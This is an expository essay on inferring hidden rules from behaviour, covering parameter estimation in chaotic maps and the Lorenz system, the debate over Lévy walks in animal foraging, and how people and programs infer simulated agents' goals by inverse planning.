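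A uniformly random $x$ is below one half with probability one half. The tent map doubles $x$ if it is below one half and replaces it with $2 - 2x$ if it is above, and in both cases the result is spread evenly over the whole range again. So after either turn the new $x$ is uniformly random, and the next turn is equally likely to go either way. Every sequence of $n$ turns therefore has probability $1/2^n$, as it does for the coin.

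The logistic map at $r = 4$ is the tent map in different coordinates. Write $x = \sin^2(\pi u/2)$, with $u$ between 0 and 1. Then

$$4x(1-x) = 4\sin^2\!\left(\tfrac{\pi u}{2}\right)\cos^2\!\left(\tfrac{\pi u}{2}\right) = \sin^2(\pi u),$$

which is also what the formula for $x$ gives after the tent map has updated $u$. Since $x$ is one half exactly when $u$ is one half, both robots switch from left to right at the same place. A logistic robot that starts at $x$ therefore makes the same turns, for ever, as a tent robot that starts at the matching $u$. A uniformly random $u$ gives $x$ the logistic map's natural distribution, so the logistic robot's turns are fair tosses too.

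Watching for longer won't solve this problem, even in principle. If the observer already knows that the robot uses the tent map, $n$ turns narrow its starting value to an interval of width $1/2^n$. But the turns give no evidence about whether the robot has a map at all.

But the match depends on the exact setting. At $r = 3.8$, once the logistic robot has settled into its long-run range, $x$ never falls below about 0.18, and the value after a left turn is always at least 0.56. The robot therefore never turns left twice in a row, whereas a coin soon would. The starting distribution also matters. If the logistic robot at $r = 4$ started from a uniformly random $x$, its first two turns would both be left in about 15% of runs, compared with 25% for the other two.

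A different measurement would separate the two maps. In the long run $x$ is below one quarter for a quarter of the time under the tent map and for a third of the time under the logistic map, so moving the robot's turning point from one half to one quarter would give them away. Resetting the robot to the same internal state and running it again would expose the coin, because only the maps repeat their turns. Setting $x$ to 0.2 distinguishes the maps at the second turn: the tent map moves to 0.4 and the robot turns left, while the logistic map moves to 0.64 and it turns right. (A tent robot running on an ordinary computer would give itself away in any case. Each step uses up one binary digit of the stored number, so after about 50 steps $x$ reaches zero and the robot turns left for ever.)

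### Fitting a long record

Fitting a whole simulated trajectory to a long record of $x$ is a poor way to estimate $r$ when the system is chaotic. To do this, one guesses $r$ and the starting value, runs the map, and adjusts the guesses until the trajectory matches the record. At $r = 4$, a small error in $r$ produces an error in $x$ that roughly doubles at each step, so over 50 steps the guess has to be within about $10^{-15}$ of the true value before the fit starts to look good. For other guesses, the misfit rises and falls erratically, with many small dips where a search can get stuck.

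In *Rising Above Chaotic Likelihoods* (2014), Du and Smith showed how hard it is to find the starting value of the logistic map even when the observer knows that $r$ is 4. They tried 1,024 starting values spread across the range and calculated how probable each made the noisy observations. The best one made the observations about $e^{132}$ times less probable than the true starting value did. Searching only a small region around the true value didn't produce a good candidate either.

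The same happens in models of animal populations. In *A comparison of inferential methods for highly non-linear state space models*, Fasiolo, Pya and Wood (2014) studied the Ricker map, in which a population that grows too large crashes in the next generation. When they left out random variation in the population, the likelihood was easy to calculate but extremely jagged at high growth rates. The likelihoods for other chaotic maps were similarly jagged.

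The simplest remedy is to predict only a step or two ahead, restarting from each observation, as in the calculation from 0.3 and 0.84. The misfit is then smooth, but the method treats each misread value as the true starting point, which can bias the estimate.

Multiple shooting avoids this by cutting the record into short segments and treating the start of each one as unknown. All segments share the same $r$, and the fit penalises any gap between the end of one segment and the start of the next. If a 50-step record is cut into five equal segments, errors grow by a factor of about a thousand within each segment, instead of about $10^{15}$ over a single run. However, the observer has to estimate many starting values as well as $r$.

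Another remedy is to give up on matching the trajectory and match its statistics. For the logistic map, let $m_1$ be the long-run average of $x$ and $m_2$ the long-run average of $x^2$. The next value has the same average as the current one, so $m_1 = r(m_1 - m_2)$, which gives

$$r = \frac{m_1}{m_1 - m_2}.$$

At $r = 4$ the averages are $1/2$ and $3/8$, and the formula correctly gives 4. Measurement noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds 0.01 to $m_2$ and raises the estimate to 4.35, unless the observer knows the noise level and subtracts the extra 0.01. According to *On Statistical Methods of Parameter Estimation for Deterministically Chaotic Time-Series* (Pisarenko and Sornette, 2003), matching averages in this way seemed to be the only method proved by then to converge on the right answer for such data.

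The inference still depends on the true map being among the candidates. The tent map's averages are $1/2$ and $1/3$, so an observer who wrongly assumed a logistic map would get $r = 3$, a setting at which the logistic map isn't chaotic and settles to a single value.

Most models don't have such a formula. In *Statistical inference for noisy nonlinear ecological dynamic systems*, Wood (2010) used simulation instead. The analyst chooses summary statistics, simulates the model many times at one list of settings, and finds the mean and covariance of the statistics. These define a "synthetic likelihood", which scores how well the observed statistics fit the simulated ones. Repeating this at other settings shows which are plausible. Wood used the method to investigate why blowfly numbers fluctuated in a classic laboratory experiment.

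The method works because the statistics change gradually with the settings even when individual trajectories do not. Wood's statistics for the Ricker map included how strongly the population at one time is related to the population up to five steps later. Poldrack warns in *Simulation-based inference* that choosing good statistics requires a deep understanding of the system's dynamics.

Fasiolo and colleagues contrast such methods, which discard some of the information, with state space methods, which use the full record and track the hidden state as it changes. A particle filter, for example, runs many simulated copies at once and after each observation keeps mainly those that agree with it, so the errors don't grow for long.

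### Seeing only part of the system

The observer may also see only some of the variables. Researchers often test methods for this on the Lorenz system, which Edward Lorenz published in 1963:

$$\dot{x} = \sigma(y - x), \qquad \dot{y} = x(\rho - z) - y, \qquad \dot{z} = xy - \beta z.$$

The Lorenz system has three settings, $\sigma$, $\rho$ and $\beta$, and is chaotic at the usual values of 10, 28 and 8/3. At those values, its largest Lyapunov exponent is about 0.906, so an error of one millionth in the starting state grows to order one in about 15 units of time.

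*Discovering dynamics and parameters of nonlinear oscillatory and chaotic systems* (Stepaniants and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for finding both the equations and the settings of such systems from partial observations. The paper also tests whether rival models are equivalent, since models with different hidden parts may produce the same visible behaviour.

One way to check for equivalence is to eliminate the hidden variables and compare what remains. For an observer who sees only $x$, the Lorenz equations reduce to

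$$\dddot{x} + (\sigma + \beta + 1)\ddot{x} + \beta(\sigma + 1)\dot{x} + x^2\dot{x} + \sigma x^3 - \sigma\beta(\rho - 1)x = \frac{\dot{x}\ddot{x} + (\sigma + 1)\dot{x}^2}{x}.$$

The coefficient of $x^3$ gives $\sigma$, the coefficient of $\ddot{x}$ then gives $\beta$, and the coefficient of $x$ gives $\rho$. An observer with a perfect record of $x$ could therefore learn all three settings without seeing $y$ or $z$.

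A rival model replaces $z$ with a hidden variable $w$ that is always twice as large. Its equations are $\dot{y} = x(\rho - w/2) - y$ and $\dot{w} = 2xy - \beta w$, and eliminating $y$ and $w$ leaves the same equation for $x$, so an observer can't tell from any record of $x$ which model is right. The observer gets the same $\sigma$, $\rho$ and $\beta$ either way, but can't determine the scale of the hidden variable.

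An observer who doesn't know the form of the equations has a harder problem. *Structural functional identifiability and model discovery in differential equation models* (2026) proves that completely unknown functions are identifiable if the observer sees every variable, but not if even one is hidden. An observer who sees every variable can read off how fast each one changes in each state the system visits. But if a variable is hidden, the observer can redefine it and adjust the unknown functions so that they still fit the same observations.

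When the form is known, the observer still has to estimate the settings from noisy data without knowing where the hidden variables started. Ahmad, Biswas and Hoffman (2026), in *A Data-Assimilation-Augmented Optimization Framework for Parameter Estimation in Dynamical Systems*, do this by running a copy of the Lorenz system with an extra term that keeps pulling its $x$ towards the recorded $x$. If the copy has the right settings, it converges to the real trajectory from any starting state, including in the unrecorded variables. If the settings are wrong, a mismatch remains. Once the effect of the arbitrary starting state has faded, they search for the settings that minimise the average mismatch. In simulations, the method recovered the settings from noisy, partial records, both when the system was chaotic and when it wasn't.

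An earlier method corrects the settings as the data arrive. *Dynamically learning the parameters of a chaotic system using partial observations* (2021) proves that, under suitable conditions, each correction shrinks the remaining error in $\sigma$ by at least a fixed factor.

Ahmad and colleagues also identify cases in which recovery can fail, including some where the system is at rest. The Lorenz system can rest at a point where $x^2 = \beta(\rho - 1)$. An observer who sees only that constant $x$ can learn the product of $\beta$ and $\rho - 1$ but neither factor, and nothing about $\sigma$. Chaotic motion takes the system through many different states, so here it gives the observer more information than rest does.

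### Choosing the statistics

Matching statistics can also fail in principle if the statistics leave out too much. Silk and colleagues searched for Lorenz settings that would produce a given set of Lyapunov exponents. When they didn't restrict the search, it ended at different combinations of settings with indistinguishable exponents. This is expected, because one of the three exponents is always zero for this kind of chaos, which leaves two informative numbers to determine three settings.

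The long-run distribution of a system's states can also not be enough to identify the system, because it shows how often the system visits each state but not in what order. In *Invariant Measures in Time-Delay Coordinates for Unique Dynamical System Identification*, Botvinick-Greenhouse, Martin and Yang (2024) trained a neural network to reproduce the Lorenz system by matching only this distribution. The network learned to leave every state unchanged, which matches the distribution as long as the states start with it.

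To fix this, they use the distribution of short sequences, such as the value of $x$ now, a moment ago and a moment before that. They prove that two systems with the same distribution are the same up to a change of coordinates, provided the sequences are long enough and the measured quantity is suitable. Adding several different measurements and a short stretch of matching trajectory removes the remaining ambiguity. With the new statistics, the network reproduced the Lorenz system accurately.

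The theorems require a smooth, reversible rule and a measurement that varies smoothly, so they don't apply to the robots that turn left and right. The logistic and tent maps aren't reversible, and each turn is either left or right. Any given sequence of turns, of any length, is equally likely from all three robots, and one of them has no deterministic rule.

Shamekh and Acquaviva (2026), in *Linking Dynamical Time Scales and Experimental Design to Parameter Identifiability*, used a neural network to select the statistics. They tested this approach on a larger model by Lorenz, with interacting slow and fast variables. Three of its settings are $c$, which controls how much faster the fast variables are; $b$, which controls the size of the fast variables; and $h$, which controls how strongly the fast and slow variables affect each other.

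When the network saw only the slow variables for 2 units of time, its estimates explained about 12% of the variation in $c$ and almost none of the variation in $b$. Extending the record to 100 units raised these figures only to 13% and 8%. But with the longer record, the network estimated $hc/b$ well, explaining 94% of its variation. This combination determines how strongly the fast variables affect the slow ones, so the network can infer it from the slow variables, much as one can infer $a \times b$ from a robot's speed. Adding averages of the fast variables to the short record helped with $c$ and $b$ far more than extending it did, raising the figures to 72% and 76%.

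A poor estimate doesn't prove that the record lacks the information. When Shamekh and Acquaviva trained the network on short records of the original Lorenz system, it explained only 30% of the variation in $\sigma$ on average over three training runs. Means, standard deviations and correlations from the same records explained 93%. The best of the three networks reached 97%, so the records contained the information and the other two runs failed to extract it.

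## Animal search paths and the rules behind them

Many animals search by making short moves within one area and then a long move to another. Ecologists have argued since the 1990s about what this pattern reveals about the animal. One candidate is the Lévy walk, a random walk in which the probability of a step of length $l$ follows a power law,

$$P(l) \propto l^{-\mu}, \qquad 1 < \mu \le 3.$$

With $\mu = 2$, steps longer than 10 metres are ten times rarer than steps longer than 1 metre, and steps longer than 100 metres are ten times rarer again. The usual alternative is a Brownian walk, in which step lengths follow an exponential distribution. If the average step in such a walk is 1 metre, only about one step in 22,000 is longer than 10 metres.

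Theorists have found that a Lévy walk with $\mu = 2$ is an efficient way to search for scarce targets that the searcher can revisit. According to the Lévy flight foraging hypothesis, natural selection should therefore have given animals adaptations for searching this way. If so, $\mu$ describes a rule inside the animal, and an observer could estimate $\mu$ from the animal's track.

### The albatrosses

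The best-known early claim appeared in *Levy flight search patterns of wandering albatrosses* (Viswanathan, Afanasyev and colleagues, 1996). Five albatrosses on Bird Island, South Georgia, each carried a logger that recorded how much of each hour the bird spent on the water. The researchers counted every unbroken run of dry hours as a flight, and assumed that the birds landed only to feed. On a graph with two logarithmic axes, the distribution of the 363 flight durations followed a straight line with a slope of about 2, as a power law with $\mu = 2$ would.

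Edwards, Phillips and colleagues (2007), in *Revisiting Lévy flight search patterns of wandering albatrosses, bumblebees and deer*, found that the longest recorded albatross "flights" included time on the nest, when a logger also stays dry. On six of the 19 trips the birds had also carried satellite transmitters, which showed in one case that 41 hours of a 46-hour "flight" came before the bird left the island. Correcting for this cut the longest flight from 99 hours to 20, and the straight line became a curve. Five of the six people who wrote the 1996 paper also co-wrote the reanalysis.

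The reanalysis added 1,416 flights from 2004, which newer loggers had timed to within 10 seconds. The longest lasted 14.9 hours, and the number of long flights fell exponentially with duration. Edwards and colleagues inferred that birds on long flights met prey at random, with a constant low probability. If so, the length of a flight depends on where the food is as well as on any internal rule the bird follows.

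The reanalysis also failed to support similar claims about deer and bumblebees. The deer data turned out to be times spent eating at one spot, and an exponential fitted them better than a power law. Neither was clearly a better fit for the bumblebee data. Boyer, Miramontes and Ramos-Fernández (2008), in *Evidence for biological Lévy flights stands*, replied that the reanalysis rested on a conceptual misunderstanding and that the new albatross data were still consistent with a Lévy process.

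### How a mixture imitates a power law

Even accurate data that fit a power law may come from an animal that doesn't follow a power-law rule. Benhamou (2007), in *How many animals really do the Lévy walk?*, pointed out that an animal whose food comes in patches may alternate between searching intensively within a patch and travelling between patches. Each mode can be an ordinary random walk, yet the combined path can look like a Lévy walk.

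Reynolds (2014), in *Mussels realize Weierstrassian Lévy walks as composite correlated random walks*, gives a recipe for the imitation. It mixes exponential distributions, each with a mean $b$ times longer than the one before and each $q$ times rarer. As the number of distributions grows, the mixture approaches a Lévy walk with

$$\mu = 1 + \frac{\ln q}{\ln b},$$

provided that $b^2$ is greater than $q$.

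Suppose an animal has three modes, with average steps of 1, 10 and 100 metres. Out of every 111 steps, it takes 100 in the first mode, 10 in the second and 1 in the third. Here $b$ and $q$ are both 10, so the recipe gives $\mu = 2$. The table shows how many of 100,000 steps should exceed each length, next to the counts for a power law with $\mu = 2$.

| Step longer than | Three exponentials | Power law |
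|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 42,200 | 36,000 |
| 3 m | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| 10 m | 4,130 | 3,600 |
| 30 m | 1,120 | 1,200 |
| 100 m | 332 | 360 |
| 300 m | 45 | 120 |
| 1,000 m | 0.04 | 36 |

For steps between 1 and 100 metres, the mixture stays within about 20% of the power law. Beyond that, long steps become much rarer in the mixture, and at 1,000 metres the two differ by a factor of nearly a thousand. But an observer needs a lot of data to detect this difference. In a record of 363 steps, as many as in the original albatross data, either rule would produce on average less than one step longer than 300 metres. If the animal had a fourth mode with an average step of 1,000 metres, the observer would have to look at steps ten times longer to see the difference.

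Few records cover a hundredfold range of step lengths. In *Incorrect Likelihood Methods Were Used to Infer Scaling Laws*, Edwards, Freeman and colleagues (2012) checked a study that had reported strong support for Lévy patterns in 14 species of ocean fish. The study had divided the fishes' dives into 129 sections, and a power law with an upper limit was the best fit for 66 of them. The fit extended over a factor of 100 in step length in only 7 of those 66.

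### The mussels

Mussels are easier to study than albatrosses because they can search in a tank. Young mussels crawl until they find a good place to attach. Neighbours shelter them from waves and predators, but too many mussels in the wider area means more competition for algae. For *Lévy Walks Evolve Through Interaction Between Movement and Environmental Complexity*, De Jager, Weissing and colleagues (2011) photographed 12 mussels on their own and 50 in groups, once a minute for several hours. A power law with $\mu$ close to 2 fitted the step lengths better than an exponential.

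They also simulated mussel movement. Mussels with an exponent $\mu$ near 2 formed clumps fastest, and a population of them could resist invasion by mutants with any other exponent. But every simulated mussel drew its step lengths from a power law, so the simulations couldn't show whether a mixture would do better.

The paper did consider a mixture but rejected it because $\mu$ stayed the same however crowded the mussels were. That result came from a programming error, and a correction six months later reported that $\mu$ does change with crowding. The correction also dealt with duplicated mussels and wrongly calculated fits, but kept the conclusion that mussels perform a Lévy walk, especially when alone.

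Jansen, Mashanova and Petrovskii (2012) then fitted mixtures to the corrected data. They compared models by the Akaike information criterion,

$$\text{AIC} = 2K - 2\ln L,$$

where $K$ is the number of settings fitted and $L$ is the likelihood of the data under the best fit. Lower is better, and a gap of 10 makes the worse model about 150 times less plausible. They analysed all 3,584 steps, and then only the 2,029 steps longer than about 0.2 mm.

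| Model | AIC, all steps | AIC, steps over 0.2 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 6,276 | 5,119 |
| Power law | 4,582 | 2,007 |
| Power law with an upper limit | 4,241 | 1,997 |
| Two exponentials | 1,818 | 2,051 |
| Three exponentials | 1,733 | 1,943 |
| Four exponentials | 1,737 | 1,947 |

A mixture of three exponentials fitted best both times. If the mixtures are left out, the power law with an upper limit fits best, which is how the original study reached its conclusion. The fitted exponent is another reason to doubt the power law, because it rose from 1.40 to 1.98 when the shortest steps were excluded, whereas a true power law would give about the same exponent either way.

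The three modes had average steps of about 0.3, 1.5 and 14.5 mm. Jansen and colleagues guessed that the shortest steps were measurement error in mussels that weren't moving, that the middle ones were shells wobbling, and that only the longest were real travel. When they removed every step shorter than 7.5 mm, half the length of a small mussel, a single exponential best fitted the remaining steps.

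The AIC only ranks the models it is given, so the top-ranked model may still be a bad one. Edwards and colleagues therefore tested whether the mussel data could plausibly have come from a power law with an upper limit, and found that they clearly could not. Rivals to the power law can fail the same kind of test. For 29,900 depth changes by bigeye tuna, the exponential fit much better than the power law but still failed.

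In their reply to Jansen, de Jager and colleagues accepted that a mixture fits better and considered what could cause it. The solitary mussels were in a bare tank, so changes in their surroundings couldn't explain a switch between modes. Pooling the 12 mussels could have created the mixture if each followed its own ordinary random walk, so the team fitted the eight mussels with enough data separately. A single exponential was best for one mussel and a mixture of two or three was best for the other seven, so pooling can't be the whole explanation. The remaining possibility was an internal switch between modes, which the team suggested might be how a mussel approximates a Lévy walk.

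### One rule or several modes

Reynolds took up this suggestion and argued that the three mussel modes are the first three terms of the recipe above. The first two average steps give $b = 5.4$ and the share of steps in the first mode gives $q = 7.5$, so $\mu$ is about 2.2, close to the value that worked best in the simulations. He thought such a match was unlikely to be due to chance.

The match is weaker than it sounds. The recipe predicts that the second mode accounts for 11% of steps, and the observed figure is 10%, but the second and third modes together account for only 13%. The recipe also predicts that the average step in the third mode is 29 times as long as in the first, but the observed ratio is 51. Reynolds suggests that the mussels lengthen their third mode to make up for a missing fourth, and gets 51 by adding the contributions of the third and fourth modes. A proper weighted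 average of the two would be about 44.

A Lévy walk and a mixture of movement modes needn't be competing explanations. An animal that picks one of three modes at random before each step behaves exactly like an animal with a single rule that draws every step from the combined three-part distribution, so a longer track won't tell them apart.

When an animal stays in one mode for a while, its short steps come in runs, and so do its long ones. A histogram of step lengths doesn't show this because it ignores the order of the steps. De Jager and colleagues therefore recommended studying how steps follow one another within a track, instead of fitting ever more elaborate curves to their lengths.

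### Changing the surroundings

If the movement pattern is a response to food or neighbours, it should change when they do. *How superdiffusion gets arrested* reports a follow-up experiment that varied how crowded mussels were. The fitted exponent rose from below 2.5 at low densities to above 3.5, outside the Lévy range, at high densities. At the lowest density, a power law fitted 83% of tracks better than an exponential did, while at high density the exponential was the better fit for 75% of tracks.

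So $\mu$ isn't a fixed property of the mussel. The mussel's own rule may still be fixed, because bumping into a neighbour can cut a long step short. But mussels that deliberately took shorter steps in a crowd could produce the same percentages. The comparison also left out mixtures, so the tracks counted as Lévy walks at low density may be mixtures too.

Limpets on a shore in Wales also varied. According to *The Weierstrassian movement patterns of snails*, the typical exponent on the lower shore was 1.43 in April and 1.15 in November, while on the upper shore it rose from 1.17 to 1.29. An observer with tracks from only one season and one part of the shore might mistake any of these numbers for the limpet's internal setting.

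A bare arena removes most outside causes of an animal's movement. If a Lévy-like pattern persists there, as it did for the solitary mussels, its source is probably inside the animal. *Signatures of chaos in animal search patterns* (Reynolds, Bartumeus and colleagues, 2016) cites an experiment in which blocking the connections between neurons in one small region of fruit flies' brains removed the Lévy-like pattern from their walking. For flies, this is stronger evidence of an internal source than any movement track.

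### Chaos as the source

Reynolds and colleagues proposed that the internal source could be chaos in the nervous system, with no random choice of step. They used the tracks of 36 mud snails, photographed on bare mud every 10 seconds for five hours. Three exponentials fitted the step lengths best, with average steps in the ratio the recipe requires. The corresponding exponent was 2.5.

To study the timing of the snails' turns, they then recorded a 1 for each picture in which a snail had turned and a 0 otherwise, and measured how strongly each frequency was present in the sequence. Turns that happened independently at random would give a flat spectrum, with all frequencies equally strong. The snails' spectrum fell roughly exponentially, which is a recognised sign of chaos. Stretches of the record that began almost alike also diverged exponentially.

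This rules out independent random turns, but it is weaker evidence for chaos. According to the paper, the exponential curve comes from the shape of the bursts in which the turns occur, so a random process that set off bursts of the same shape should produce the same curve. Nobody recorded the snails' neurons. Other researchers have found chaos in mollusc neurons, but it isn't known whether those neurons control movement.

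Reynolds and colleagues applied the test to 50 mussels, found a flat spectrum, and concluded that the mussels' movements weren't chaotic. They suggested that a mussel's shell might prevent its neurons from controlling its movements closely enough. But a flat spectrum can't exclude chaos. The robot that turned left and right by the logistic map at $r = 4$ was chaotic, and its turns would also give a flat spectrum because they are indistinguishable from coin tosses.

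### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Ecologists still disagree about whether the Lévy walk is a useful idea. In *Understanding movements of organisms*, Pyke called for abandoning it. Sims (2015) uses "Lévy-like" for any behaviour that a power law with an upper limit approximates well, and treats its cause as a separate question. *The Lévy flight foraging hypothesis* (2025) likewise warns against confusing a Lévy pattern with the process behind it. It also criticises the common practice of comparing Lévy walks only with Brownian ones, which was Jansen's objection to the mussel study in 2012.

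Part of the debate is now about which search strategy is optimal, rather than which one animals use. *Lévy walkers inside spherical shells with absorbing boundaries* (Caramês, 2026) again finds that a Lévy walk with $\mu = 2$ is optimal when a searcher can revisit targets without limit. *Evolutionary foraging in grids* (2026) finds that intermittent search emerges instead when the landscape is finite and the food runs out. Benhamou's *Foraging modes, foraging scales, and the failure of the Lévy Foraging Hypothesis* reports that a mixture of two Brownian walks outperforms a Lévy walk in patchy surroundings if the animal always notices the prey it meets.

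These results can all be true, since they rest on different assumptions about the animal's surroundings. An observer could use them to narrow the list of candidate rules, but only after finding out whether the animal's food grows back, how patchy it is, and how reliably the animal detects it. Even then, the animal may not use the rule that works best in theory.

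## People and programs guessing the states of simulated agents

People readily see motives in movement. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed viewers a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around, and the viewers described the shapes as if they had goals and intentions. In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009), Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe cite later experiments in which adults did this even when told not to, and infants of six to twelve months expected a moving shape to take an efficient route to its goal.

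Agreement among viewers doesn't show that they are right, though, because an animator designed the movements in the film and the shapes had no motives. If every viewer calls one triangle a bully, we learn only how people interpret movement. To measure accuracy, researchers need agents whose internal workings they already know. People who program their own agents have this knowledge, while ecologists studying mussels don't.

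### Twelve agents with six settings

Pantelis and Feldman (2010), in *Exploring the mental space of autonomous intentional agents*, built such agents, inspired by Braitenberg's vehicles. Each agent was a small triangle on a screen, 4 units long. At every time step it found the nearest other agent and accelerated towards it or away from it. Six settings, one for each range of distances, determined the direction and strength of the acceleration. For example, setting 1 applied when the other agent was within 5 units, and setting 5 when it was between 40 and 70 units away. Pantelis and Feldman made 12 agents by choosing their settings at random.

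Eight students each watched 220 scenes lasting 15 seconds. Each scene contained three red agents that shared one list of settings, three blue agents that shared another, and a white agent with a third. The students said whether the white agent was behaving more like the reds or the blues. Pantelis and Feldman used these answers to draw a map that placed agents close together if they seemed similar, and then compared each agent's position with its settings. Only setting 5 was clearly related to position; its correlation with one of the map's two dimensions was −0.80.

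In a second experiment, seven other students steered one agent with a mouse and picked the odd one out among three kinds. Setting 5 again had the only clear correlation, this time −0.62. Six settings and two dimensions give 12 correlations, and the chance that at least one would be that large by luck is roughly one in three, which weakens the evidence. Both experiments also used the same 12 agents, so a quirk in their random settings could have affected both results. Still, setting 5 stood out both times, and not because the students saw it in action most often, since the distance between an agent and its nearest neighbour was more often in three of the other ranges.

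The other five settings could in principle be inferred from behaviour. A program given the form of the rule and a record of every agent's position could measure how an agent accelerated at each distance, and from that work out the setting for every range the agent had visited. The students judged similarity by eye, so their answers show what people notice, which is much less than can be inferred from the behaviour.

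The students also disagreed with each other a good deal. Pantelis and Feldman attribute this partly to the "chaotic interaction" between agents, although they didn't test for chaos in the technical sense. Each scene started from random positions and velocities, and how an agent appeared to behave depended on the agents around it. An agent that always approaches its neighbour will seem to chase one that flees, but may end up pushing or circling another.

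Seven more students rated each agent from 1 (most hostile) to 5 (most friendly). An agent's position on the map predicted its average rating, with a correlation of magnitude 0.77, though Pantelis and Feldman had first rotated the map to get the best fit. The agents that seemed most hostile tended to approach others that were 40 to 70 units away. Like Braitenberg's type 2b, none of the agents had hostility in its program.

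### Naming the hidden state

Pantelis, Cholewiak and colleagues (2011), in *Perception of intentions and mental states in autonomous virtual agents*, asked viewers to watch a simulated agent move and name its state, an answer that could be right or wrong. *Perceiving intentions and goals within virtual worlds*, a page from IGERT, the graduate training programme behind the project, describes the agents as having simulated senses and a memory of the recent past, and moving among food and obstacles. At any moment each agent was in one of four states: exploring, gathering food, attacking or fleeing.

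IGERT's *Intentions in virtual environments* reports that viewers identified the agents' states correctly 52% of the time, about twice the rate expected from random guessing among four options. The value of that score depends on how the agents divided their time. If they spent half of it gathering food, a viewer who always answered "gathering" would score 50% without watching. But the paper also reports a strong correlation between viewers' answers and the true states, which couldn't result from giving the same answer every time.

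The team then built a Bayesian model of the task, described in IGERT's *Ability to infer intentionality of living, moving entities*. The model combines the agent's current behaviour with the probability of each state given the previous one. If an agent was fleeing a moment ago and is still moving away from its neighbour, the model would probably still classify it as fleeing, even though an exploring agent might move in the same way.

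The team fitted this model to the agents' true states, not to the viewers' answers, yet its output matched the viewers' answers better than it matched the true states. The model and the viewers must therefore have made many of the same mistakes. Perhaps the agents' movements were misleading at those moments, as when an agent heading for food was also heading towards another agent. Or perhaps the model and the viewers relied on the same limited cues. If so, a model that used more of the trajectory could do better.

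In his 2013 thesis, *Using autonomous virtual agents to study the perception of intention*, Pantelis compared these agents with others that had gone through simulated evolution. He treated the evolved agents as more rational, and viewers were better at telling their states apart. One explanation is that people assume an agent acts sensibly, and so do worse when it doesn't.

### Inverse planning

Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe turned this assumption into a calculation that they call inverse planning. It infers an agent's probable goal from its actions, the reverse of choosing actions to reach a goal.

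The observer first lists the possible goals and gives each a prior probability, which is how likely it seems before the agent moves. For each goal, the observer then works out how likely a near-rational agent would be to act as this one did. This is the likelihood. Multiplying the two, and rescaling so that the results add up to 1, gives the posterior probability of each goal:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal})\,P(\text{goal}).$$

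All of these probabilities also take the agent's surroundings into account. A near-rational agent usually takes the cheapest route but sometimes doesn't. If $C(a)$ is the total cost of reaching the goal by route $a$, the agent chooses that route with probability

$$P(a \mid \text{goal}) = \frac{e^{-\beta C(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-\beta C(a')}}.$$

The setting $\beta$ controls how consistently the agent picks the cheapest route. At $\beta = 0$ it chooses at random.

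Here is a simplified version of one of their mazes. An agent is heading for either A or B, which the observer considers equally likely. There is a wall in the way, with a gap in it. Getting to B costs 8 through the gap and 10 around the wall. Getting to A costs 10 through the gap and 9 around the wall. The agent goes around. With $\beta = 1$, the likelihoods are

$$P(\text{around} \mid A) = \frac{e^{-9}}{e^{-9} + e^{-10}} \approx 0.73, \qquad P(\text{around} \mid B) = \frac{e^{-10}}{e^{-10} + e^{-8}} \approx 0.12.$$

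The posterior probability of A is therefore $0.73 / (0.73 + 0.12)$, or about 86%. If the wall had no gap, the agent would have to go around it whatever its goal, and the probability would stay at 50%. How strongly a movement indicates the agent's goal depends on what else the agent could have done.

The result also depends on what the observer assumes. If B had seemed nine times as likely as A beforehand, the posterior probability of A would be only 41%. If $\beta$ is 2, it rises from 86% to 98%, and if $\beta$ is 0 it stays at 50%. An agent that was heading for B but preferred long routes would also have gone around the wall, and the observer rules it out only by assuming near-rationality. (The same problem affects attempts to infer an agent's whole reward function.)

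To test whether people reason like this, Baker and colleagues showed 16 participants a dot moving through mazes with three marked goals. The researchers told them the dot was an alien heading for one of the goals, paused the film partway, and asked how likely each goal was. When the dot went around a wall with a gap, participants gave a lower rating to the goal that was quicker to reach through the gap, but they soon raised it if the dot later turned towards that goal. They didn't lower the rating when the wall was solid.

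The model that best matched people's ratings allowed the agent to change its goal on the way. One alternative gave the agent a single fixed goal and erratic movement, another gave it an errand to do first, and a third used only its latest move. Baker and colleagues give the example of a woman in the street who stops, turns and runs back the way she came. She may be moving erratically, may have changed her mind, or may have just posted a letter. Her path fits all three explanations, so the observer's choice depends on how likely each one seemed beforehand.

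This is evidence about how people infer goals, not about how accurately they do it. The experimenters drew the dot's paths themselves, so the dot, like Heider and Simmel's triangles, had no goal.

### When the agent may not know

These models assume that the agent can see the whole maze. If it might not know about the gap, the observer has two things to infer from one movement. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the agent knows about the gap, whichever goal it has. An agent that doesn't know will certainly go around the wall. After seeing the agent go around, the observer should assign these probabilities:

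| | Heading for A | Heading for B |
|---|---|---|
| Knows about the gap | 26% | 4% |
| Doesn't know | 35% | 35% |

The probability of A has fallen from 86% to 61%, because not knowing about the gap could also explain why the agent didn't use it. The observer should now think it 70% likely that the agent doesn't know about the gap. Showing the agent the gap before it sets off would rule out that explanation.

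In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) extended inverse planning with a model that infers what an agent wants, believes and has perceived, all at once.

### A program trained on the answers

Researchers can also train a neural network on many examples instead of writing down a model of how agents plan. They call programs that infer mental states from behaviour "machine theory of mind". In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) trained such a program on simulated pedestrians on a map with 24 places in six categories. On each trip, a pedestrian chose a category, such as food, according to its preferences. It then chose a place in that category that it believed was open, and walked there by a near-shortest route. Every place was open,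 so any belief that a place was closed was false.

Beliefs and preferences can be impossible to separate in a setup like this. Suppose a pedestrian divides its visits 50%, 25%, 15% and 10% among four cafés, then comes to believe that the first is closed and divides its visits 50%, 30% and 20% among the other three. A second pedestrian believes that all four are open, but never wants to go to the first and prefers the others in those same proportions. The two will behave identically as long as their beliefs stay the same. Telling both that the first café is open would distinguish them, since only the first pedestrian would go back to it.

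Doering and colleagues deal with this by giving the network ten trips from the pedestrian's past, five recent ones, and part of the current one. If the pedestrian used to visit a café but has stopped, it may believe the café is closed. A change in taste would look the same, but preferences never change in this simulation.

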